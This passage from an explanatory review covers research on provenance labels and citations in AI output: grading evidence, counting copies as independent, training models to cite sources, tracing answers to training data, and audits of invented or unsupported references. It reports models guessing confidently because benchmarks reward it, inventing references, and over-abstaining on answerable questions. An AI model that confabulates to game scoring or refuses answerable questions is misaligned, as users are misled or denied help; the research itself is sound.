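The task was also unusually hard because the models saw only the claim and none of the studies behind it. A genealogist who saw only the sentence "Anna Reid died at 58" could not classify the informant either. The experiment gives good reason to distrust a grade that a model assigns without seeing the evidence, but it doesn't show how well a model would grade a document it was given.

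Ratings of clinical trials are a closer test of that. Reviewers judge a trial's "risk of bias", the likelihood that flaws in the study distorted its result. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, four models agreed with human reviewers only slightly better than chance on the newer of two standard rating tools, with kappas of 0.06 to 0.13. On the older tool, the kappas were 0.27 to 0.39.

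Human reviewers also disagree with one another. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found that the model's agreement with people was well above the agreement reported between some pairs of reviewers, but clearly below the highest reported figures of around 80%. *Can AI assess literature like experts?*, a more favourable study of 91 articles, found that two models' ratings were close to human ones, especially on simple checklists. Results were worse with tools that required several steps of judgment. If the same holds for provenance labels, a model would apply a few simple classes more reliably than a detailed scale.

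Ordinary web pages may be easier for models to rate. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a model-based evaluator that scores pages on eight measures, including accuracy, freshness and authority. They report that it closely matches expert judgments, and they used it to rate 3,996 sources cited by AI systems and Google Search.

Even a correct grade can get lost when software combines it with other scores. The system in *Structured Relevance Assessment for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) grades sources from A to E, with F for those it cannot judge, and then adds the grade to a measure of relevance:

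score = α × relevance + β × reliability, where α + β = 1

With illustrative weights of 0.7 for relevance and 0.3 for reliability, a page with a relevance of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1 scores 0.66. A page with a relevance of 0.5 and a reliability of 1.0 scores 0.65 and ranks below it. Separate labels for relevance and reliability would let the reader see that the top result was unreliable.

### Recognising copies and counting them correctly

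Genealogists check whether sources are independent before counting them, and medical reviewers likewise check whether several papers report on the same trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this too. In one example, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The model already had the main report of the STRIVE trial, and then received either a later paper on STRIVE or a report from a separate trial.

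When asked directly which paper came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all 30 calls, ten for each of three medical topics. But when asked to weigh the evidence, it counted the second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation in all 15 calls. It did not make this mistake with exact repeats. A model can therefore correctly identify that two sources share an origin when asked, but still count them as independent when weighing evidence.

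On two further topics, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced GPT-5.5's error rate from four calls in five to none, and the model still counted the independent trials. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error every time even with the instruction. The study covers few topics, and the repeated calls show only that the behaviour is stable within each topic.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested how copies of a report affect models' belief in a claim. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, supported by news reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. In one version, they included a note that the three reports were reprints of a single wire story.

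| Model | Accepted with one report | With three copies | With three copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted to the note too strongly. Its acceptance fell to zero, when it should have returned to about 64%, because three copies of one story are worth as much as one report. It also rejected true claims about invented people. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) similarly notes that an instruction about sources can reduce the weight a model gives to evidence that is not a copy. A correct provenance label can therefore make a model less accurate if the model treats it as a warning.

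Software can find many copies before they reach a model. Metales and colleagues' detector linked 18.9% of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy from another outlet. It caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a model had fully reworded. A second detector, which checks whether a report mentions any new people, places or organisations, was very good at distinguishing such rewrites from independent reports, but it recognised only 17% of the articles that journalists had derived from a shared source.

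### Whether any of this reduces false claims

None of these experiments counted a model's false claims with and without provenance labels. GenProve comes closest, because Wei and colleagues also had the answers rated for accuracy, fluency and completeness, ignoring the labels. Human experts gave the original Qwen3-8B 4.03 out of 5 and GenProve 4.29, but a model acting as judge gave them 4.02 and 3.98. The experts' higher rating for GenProve could reflect more fluent or complete answers rather than more accurate ones, and GenProve had been trained to write like the reference answers.

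In the one test that measured truthfulness, having a model rate the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before rewriting its answers made almost no difference. *ConflictScore* (2026) tried this in a preliminary experiment on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. The model's score rose from 85.03 to 85.19, a difference small enough to be chance.

The clearest reduction came from removing copies, though it was in the false claims that models accept as true rather than those they write. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and then showed the models only one report from each group of detected copies. This filter cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 57–67% to 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. Llama 3.2 improved by similar amounts. The filter also reduced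 acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2.

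## Experiments on labelling claims taken from a model's memory

The label "from memory" gives a reader no document to check, unlike the label "copied from the certificate". Researchers have tried to improve on it by training models to name the documents they learned from, searching the training data for a model's words, and scoring models on how well they judge their own answers.

### Training a model to name its documents

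Ordinary training does little to teach a model where a fact came from, because the model can usually predict the next token in a document without identifying the document. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) therefore gave each document an identifier and included it in the training text.

The 100,000 documents each combine facts about two to four fictitious people, and no fact appears in more than one document. Each document's identifier consists of the first three letters of each person's surname, so a document about Marleigh Austin, Isaiah Brown, Lora Johnston and Kyle Goodwin has the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh".

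TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, was first trained on all the documents with their identifiers. It was then trained to answer questions and cite the right identifier, but only for half of the documents. The test consisted of 20,000 questions about the other half.

When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model learned to link it to the document as a whole and did badly on questions about single facts. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better. The model then answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and for 47.3% of those its first choice of document was the right one, so it gave both the right answer and the right source about 42% of the time.

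When two questions were about different people with the same surname, the model's top ten identifiers hardly overlapped, which suggests it wasn't just picking identifiers that contained the surname. With random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, it still ranked the right document first 39.8% of the time.

Repeating the identifiers also made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A less damaging method put the identifier only at the end of each document and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

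The main weakness for provenance labels is that the software let the model write only identifiers that exist. This rules out invented sources, but it also gives an invented claim the identifier of a real document. A model that made up the Reids' four children could not have written "none identified". Khalifa and colleagues scored citations only for correct answers, so their results don't show what the model cites when it confabulates.

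The answers themselves improved, from 80.9% correct without identifiers to 88.8% with them. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that learning to cite ties the model more closely to its training data. However, the random numbers led to even better answers (95.9% correct) with worse citations, so answers and citations don't necessarily improve together.

### Citing real documents

Without special training, models are very bad at citing from memory. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, mention studies from 2023 and 2024 in which up to 91.4% of the references were invented. They tried to teach models to cite documents from memory by title, using Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents that no model could have seen.

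Passive indexing, which only adds each document's title to the end of its text, again achieved little. Active indexing adds practice questions that link titles and facts in both directions. Some name a document and ask about something in it. Others require facts from several documents, and their answers cite each document by title. The extra text was about seven times as long as the original documents.

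The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The answer scores use a different measure in each row, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Questions about | Citation precision, passive | Citation precision, active | Answer score, passive | Answer score, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 24.1% | 30.9% | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 14.5 | 17.6 |
| scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 65.7 | 66.6 |
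| fictional documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | 24.8 | 31.9 |

Even after active indexing, about seven in ten citations were wrong. The true error rate may be somewhat lower, because for the last two rows a citation counted as correct only if it matched one reference document. Precision was still rising when Huang and colleagues increased the extra text to 16 times the original, and larger models did better.

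The model did more than guess plausible titles. In a separate test on the fictional documents, the right title ranked on average 208th out of 6,822 for closeness in meaning to the question and answer. Precision was still about 40% for the questions whose wording gave the least help.

Answering a question correctly and citing the source were quite separate abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had no indexing training, scored 93.0 for its answers about scientific papers and 0 for its citations. The comparison is a little unfair, because GPT-4.1 could write any title, while software restricted the other models to titles on the list. But the same gap appeared within a single model. After many passes through the documents with passive indexing, Qwen2.5-7B could name 74.6% of the fictional documents when given the full text, but only 6.0% when given a question and its own answer. With active indexing,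 the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%.

A correct title also means different things for different documents. The facts in the fictional documents appear nowhere else, so the correct title identifies where the model learned them. The model had probably read a Wikipedia fact on many pages before learning to attach a title, so the article supports the claim but may not be the source of the model's belief. Both experiments also avoided the problem of copies, since Khalifa and colleagues put each fact in one document and Huang and colleagues merged near-duplicates.

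A title recalled from memory is most useful as a lead. A reader or a search tool can open the document in a minute, and if it supports the claim, the claim no longer depends on the model's memory. Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit from combining citations from memory with retrieved documents. The combination generally did best, while citations from memory did better than retrieved documents when the search tool was poor and worse when it was good.

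### Tracing an answer to the training text

Developers can also leave the model as it is and search its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that does this for three OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data is public. For the largest of them, the data amounts to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system works in five steps:

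1. It finds the longest runs of words in the answer that also appear, word for word, in the training data. A run can't continue past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive runs, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten training documents for each run.
4. It merges runs that overlap, and snippets that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how much wording they share with the question and the answer.

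The software measures how distinctive a run of tokens is by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens. A run of three tokens that each make up 1% of the training text scores 0.01³, or one in a million. A run of three that each make up 0.001% scores one in a thousand trillion. The second run is more distinctive, so the software would give it priority when choosing which runs to keep.

Tracing an answer through trillions of tokens took only about 4.5 seconds on average because the developers had sorted the text in advance, much like a dictionary. The documents were moderately relevant. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o gave the top document an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50.

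### Why a match does not show a cause

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. Suppose an OLMo model wrote "Anna Keller married Thomas Reid in Hull", and the system found "Anna Keller married" in one document and "Thomas Reid in Hull" in another. Every word would have a match, but neither document would mention the couple. Even if one document contained the whole sentence, its writer might go on to dismiss it as a family legend.

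A document that supports a claim may still have had no influence on it, because the model could have learned the fact from a differently worded account. Researchers could test this directly by retraining the model without the document and seeing whether the claim disappears, but doing so for each claim would take far too much computation. They can estimate the effect with mathematical tools called influence functions, but according to Liu, Blanton and colleagues these also take too much computation for trillions of tokens.

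Copies would produce misleading results even in a perfect test. If 200 web pages give the same birth date, retraining the model without just one of them would not change its answer, so testing each page this way would identify none of them as responsible. Researchers would have to group the copies first and remove each group as a whole.

Exact matching also works poorly when someone has reworded the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on program code with renamed variables and functions. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a method that compares overall fingerprints of the text, on a measure of how highly the true source ranked. The new names broke each passage into short fragments that also appeared in many other documents.

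Matches can also be in the wrong part of an answer. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's moral judgments, 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% were in the decision. Decisions are presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the difference. Still, the matches were better evidence for the source of the model's phrases than for the source of its conclusions.

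Tracing might be more informative when it finds nothing. A failed web search is usually only a negative finding, but OLMoTrace searches everything the model learned from. If no training document mentioned Anna Keller and Thomas Reid together, that would be strong evidence that the model had no basis for giving them four children. Tracing would also distinguish the invented children from the remark about Hull, which a plain "from memory" label cannot do. The search would have to match reworded text, and for most commercial models only the developer has the data to run it.

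OLMoTrace runs after the model has answered, so it doesn't reduce confabulation by itself. A developer would have to add a step that removes or marks the claims with no trace.

### Why models guess

A model that can't identify where it learned something could still express uncertainty about it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models often guess instead because their training and tests reward guessing. They compare models to students taking a hard exam, who should always guess if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank.

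*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists many well-known tests that grade this way, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. It adds that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones, which has the same effect on models.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let p be the chance that the answer is right and k the number of points a wrong answer costs. Answering then earns p − k(1 − p) on average, and declining earns 0, so answering pays only when:

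p > k ÷ (1 + k)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a one-point penalty, a guess is worth making only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a nine-point penalty, only if it is more than 90% likely.

Kalai and colleagues want the tests that dominate the leaderboards to change their scoring, because they doubt that extra tests for hallucination would be enough. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing is due to scoring. A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model can tell its good guesses from its bad ones. The small models that Mason and Anand tested were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, so a confidence threshold would have kept the wrong answers.

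Instructions to abstain can also make models too cautious. In a small test of 50 questions in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), telling GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to abstain when evidence was lacking stopped them from giving unfounded answers, but they declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

### Scoring stated confidence

A probability for each claim would be more informative than a choice between answering and declining. Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns to a claim. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

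Suppose a model remembers that the Reids moved to Leeds, and 70% of the claims it remembers equally well are true. The table compares the Brier score with the plain difference, which isn't a proper scoring rule.

| Stated confidence | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For the honest answer of 70%, the Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, the lowest in its column. Under the plain difference, the model would do best by claiming to be certain. In general, if q is the stated probability and p the true one:

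expected Brier score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is zero only when q equals p.

The Brier score also discourages a model from giving every claim the same label. If 70% of a model's claims are true and it states 70% for all of them, it is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. If another model correctly rates half of the same claims as 95% likely and the other half as 45% likely, it scores about 0.15, and its readers know which half to check.

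Developers can use the Brier score as a reward in training, but not on its own, because a model that chooses its own claims could get a perfect score by writing absurd ones and giving them a probability of 0%. One solution is to give a point for each true claim and subtract the Brier score. If the model honestly reports its confidence p in a claim, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so it does best by choosing the most probable claim.

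This reward still wouldn't stop the model from confabulating. If declining earns nothing, a guess with a stated probability of 10% earns 0.1² = 0.01, so the model should guess. To make it decline, the developer has to reward declining too. If declining earned 0.25, the model would do best to answer only when p² is above 0.25, which means a probability above 50%.

Ordinary hedges such as "probably" are a poor substitute for trained probabilities. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found them in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the hedges did contain some information, but they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.56. The models were not asked to hedge, and they might do better if asked for a confidence label.

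The same study included questions that left out something essential, such as which person or place they were about. Only 27 of 471 answers (5.7%) began by stating an assumption or pointing out the gap. This matters for any scheme based on genealogy, because genealogists need a precise question to classify evidence.

### How often current models guess

The most useful current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The first version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no documents or search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident.

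Another model then grades each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The firm defines its measure of guessing as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

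The rate is the number of questions the model answered incorrectly divided by the number it didn't get fully right.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses the same definition for the current version, which has 3,000 questions. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

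As the next table shows, a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 are calculated from its rate and its net score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
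| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gets the most questions right, but about one in five of its answers is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon gets only about one in 25 answers wrong, but it leaves about half the questions without a full answer. Which model is better depends on whether a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one.

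A low rate is therefore not enough by itself. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard ranked a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, first with a rate of 1%. A model that never answered would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0. That net score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025, when the best score was 4.8. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54 on a harder set of questions, so declining every question is no longer competitive.

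How often models guess can change quickly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. The newer model mostly declined more often when it would have been wrong, so the drop reflects less confabulation and not just more hedging. Part of this improvement was lost in GPT-6.2 Astra, whose rate rose to 59%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 38 percentage points lower than for Gemini 3 Pro.

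The firm has partly adopted the change that Kalai and colleagues called for. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test 10% of the weight in the firm's overall index, and avoiding wrong answers another 5%. A model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results would lose about 0.0040 index points for a wrong guess and gain about 0.0029 for a right one, so guessing would raise its expected score only if the answer had a better than 58% chance of being right. But the index also includes HLE-Diamond, a test on which models state their confidence but are scored only on correct answers, so guessing there can raise the score but not lower it.

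Other figures called hallucination rates may measure something else. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later the same day gave 2%, while Artificial Analysis measured 51%. A developer who puts such a rate on a label would have to define it.

### Making "undetermined" informative

Almost every claim from memory is "undetermined" in the genealogical sense, so readers would learn little from the label if a model applied it strictly. It would be more useful to give the origin of all these claims as "from memory" and reserve "undetermined" for those whose chance of being true is below a stated threshold, such as 50%.

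Developers would then have to check that the model doesn't use the label too often or too rarely. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) scores declined questions in a way that also suits labels:

precision = false claims labelled "undetermined" ÷ all claims labelled "undetermined"

recall = false claims labelled "undetermined" ÷ all false claims

In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 claims were false, and the model graded 190 claims "low", of which 120 were false. If "undetermined" replaced "low", its precision would be 63% (120/190) and its recall 40% (120/300). A model that labelled every claim "undetermined" would have 100% recall and 30% precision.

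The F1 score barely differs between the two models (0.49 for the first and 0.46 for the second), although the second model's labels are useless. The net score from AA-Omniscience works better here if an "undetermined" claim counts as a declined question. The first model then gets (630 − 180) ÷ 10 = 45, while a model that never used the label would get 40 and one that always used it would get 0.

The Gemini results suggest that a leading model can use such a label well, at least for short factual questions. They don't show that it could do so in ordinary prose, where a model makes many claims that nobody asked about and would have to notice each one before labelling it.

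"Undetermined" also doesn't have to be the final label. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with modest knowledge can still be a good choice for work with search tools if it reliably recognises what it doesn't know. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got only 16% of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of just 26%. Such a model could treat the label as an instruction to search. If it wasn't sure whether the Reids had four children, it could look for the family in the census and cite that instead of its memory.

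## Audits of citations in deployed systems

AI search engines already attach a simple provenance label, a citation, to many of their sentences. In an early audit, in February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat). Human raters compared each sentence with the pages it cited. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. The share of fully supported sentences ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity.

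Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%, partly because it stayed close to the wording of its sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution that its citations supported but that didn't answer the question.

A citation can also fail in ways that these raters did not record. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Genealogists would split the last question further.

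| Genealogical question | Failure | What an auditor has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | invented source | the web address or catalogue entry |
| Does it say this? | unsupported claim | the text of the source |
| Is it independent of the other sources? | copy that passes for confirmation | where the source got its information |
| How did the informant know? | hearsay that passes for firsthand knowledge | who supplied the information |

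Most audits of AI products cover only the first two rows.

### Sources that do not exist

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 web addresses from answers by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some were search assistants, and others were deep-research agents, which search many times and then write a long report. If an address didn't work, the researchers looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they counted the page as having gone offline. If it didn't, they counted the address as invented.

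By this test, 3.0% to 13.3% of the addresses were invented, depending on the system. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate, and another 5.2% of its addresses had gone offline. For OpenAI's Deep Research, 3.5% were invented and 6.6% had gone offline. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high, because a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would count as invented.

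Web addresses that don't work are the easiest citation failure to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests an address and searches a web archive. The share of addresses that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify some of the remaining addresses, up to a fifth of them for Claude. When the researchers tried a sample of these in a real browser, most worked or at least existed. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

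Results for medical chatbots vary. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that 18.2% to 50.0% of ChatGPT's references were invented, and 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek's. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found no invented links in the answers of four chatbots, although some links to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention no longer worked.

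*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested biomedical research agents built on open-weight models and found that only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations had invented identifiers. One model, GLM-5.1, had a much higher rate, mainly because it gave registration numbers for clinical trials "based on training knowledge". A "from memory" label would have been a useful warning on those numbers. But in 15.9% of the citations to real records, the record did not support the claim, and a check for existence alone would have passed these citations too.

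### Invented references in court and in print

Invented references can do more harm once someone copies them into a formal document. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York attorney submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The court sanctioned the attorney in 2023, as Rao and colleagues recount.

A provenance label could have helped at some steps but not at others. When ChatGPT wrote the citations, a label it wrote itself would have offered little protection, since it could have invented that too. A label from the surrounding software would have been better. If ChatGPT had not opened any court records, the software would have marked every case "none identified", whether or not the case was real. The attorney could not have told from these labels which cases were false, but would have known to look them all up.

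An ordinary legal citation is precise enough to look up, and looking it up exposes an invented case. A provenance label in the chat window would probably have been lost by the time the brief reached the court. The judge would have seen only the citations, which look the same for real and invented cases.

Invented references are also widespread in research. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented ones. They were especially common in papers whose wording suggested help from AI. Reviewers do catch some. At ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they noticed AI-generated references in a paper co-authored by researchers at Tsinghua University, which led to its withdrawal. But according to Yin, preprint moderators and journals catch only a fraction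 of invented references.

### Sources that do not say what the answer says

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used SourceCheckup, an automated tool, to audit seven models' medical answers, covering 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. They found that 50% to 90% of the answers, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

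An earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), describes the method. GPT-4 was used to judge whether sources supported each statement, and its judgments matched the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time. A statement counted as supported if any source in the answer supported it, even if the answer cited that source for something else. A reader who opened only the page cited next to a statement could therefore find no support there more often than the figures suggest.

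*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine search engines and research agents on 303 questions, with results as of 27 August 2025. GPT-5 judged whether each source supported each statement, in about 80,000 checks. The table shows two measures for five research modes. "Unsupported" is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports, and "accurate citations" is the paper's version of citation precision.

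| System | Unsupported | Accurate citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The most extreme figures are doubtful. Perplexity's average report had about 30 statements and six citations, so three or four citations were accurate. About seven of the statements were relevant, and almost none of those were supported. These figures are consistent only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements the judge marked irrelevant. Elsewhere the paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%. GPT-5's verdicts on support also correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62).

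In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in their own research agent, so the results apply to the models and not to the companies' products. Another model judged whether each cited page supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked, but only 39% to 77% of the citations passed this check. The check was strict in one respect, because it treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it. The study may have used fewer than the stated 130 questions, since the percentages of successful reports all fit a total of 30.

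In one experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how much the agent could search. When they raised the limit from 2 to 150 tool uses, the share of citations that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suggest that the models lose track of which page each piece of information came from. The Genealogical Proof Standard requires both a reasonably exhaustive search and accurate citations, but in this experiment the citations became less accurate when the agent could search more.

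### Three audits of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above its search results, and more than two billion people see them. Three audits from 2026 tested them in different ways. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes an audit that Oumi, a company selling tools for building AI models, did for the *New York Times*. The other two are by academics: Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, and Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*

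| | Webb | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of searches | early 2026 | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Queries | difficult factual questions | trending searches | health questions |
| Claims checked | 4,876 | 98,020 | 12,175 |
| Judge | HallOumi++, Oumi's own model | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi, an earlier Oumi model |
| Text that had to support the claim | passages that Google had linked to | any readable page cited in the overview | pages cited for that statement |

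Because of these differences, the three sets of results can't show whether Overviews got better or worse during the year, or whether they are less reliable on health.

In Oumi's audit, the linked passages supported 67% of the claims. Other parts of the same pages might have supported some of the rest. Oumi also ran 158 of the queries before and after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3, using the same method, so the results are comparable. The share of overviews with the right answer rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both right and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

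Xu and colleagues sorted claims into five classes. The cited pages clearly supported 84.6% of the claims, supported 4.4% in vaguer terms, contradicted 2.7%, and did not address 7.0%. For the remaining 1.4%, the sources conflicted. One contradicted claim was that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, when the cited pages described only a loop around it. Human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 model verdicts they checked.

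The "vague" class includes a claim about when the 2026 Oscars would end. No source gave a time for that year, so the support came from the previous year's ending time and the show's usual length. A genealogist would call this indirect evidence, but in the total it counts as support in the same way as a direct statement.

In the health audit, HallOumi classified 47.1% of the cited statements as supported by the cited pages. It was stricter than human coders, and Agnoli and colleagues' corrected estimate is 56.7%, with a margin of error of about ±12 percentage points. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One overview included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which appeared on none of the cited pages. Overviews with no citations were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

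### Whether supported answers are more accurate

Agnoli and colleagues also scored the overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. Overviews with better-supported statements scored no higher. Overviews without citations did about as well as those with them, earning 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for those with citations.

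The accuracy scores mostly measured omissions, which have no citations to check, so this result is not strong evidence that citations don't matter. Of the points that overviews lost for accuracy, 89% were for leaving out something the doctors wanted and 11% were for stating something wrong. To test whether supported claims are more often true, auditors would have to judge the truth of each claim separately.

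Oumi's figures suggest a modest connection between whether an overview is correct and whether its sources support its claims. Sources supported about 68% of the claims in overviews that answered the question correctly, compared with about half in overviews that got it wrong. Many wrong answers still contained supported claims.

### Copies and hearsay

If a search engine gave Anna Reid's age and cited a transcript of the burial register and two online family trees that copied it, an auditor who checked only support would give the answer full marks. None of the audits above measured how often this happens. *DeepTRACE* comes closest with a measure called source necessity, the share of the listed sources that an answer needs to support all its statements. If two pages support the same statement and nothing else, only one counts as necessary. But the measure does not distinguish a second page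 that reprints the first from one that is an independent source.

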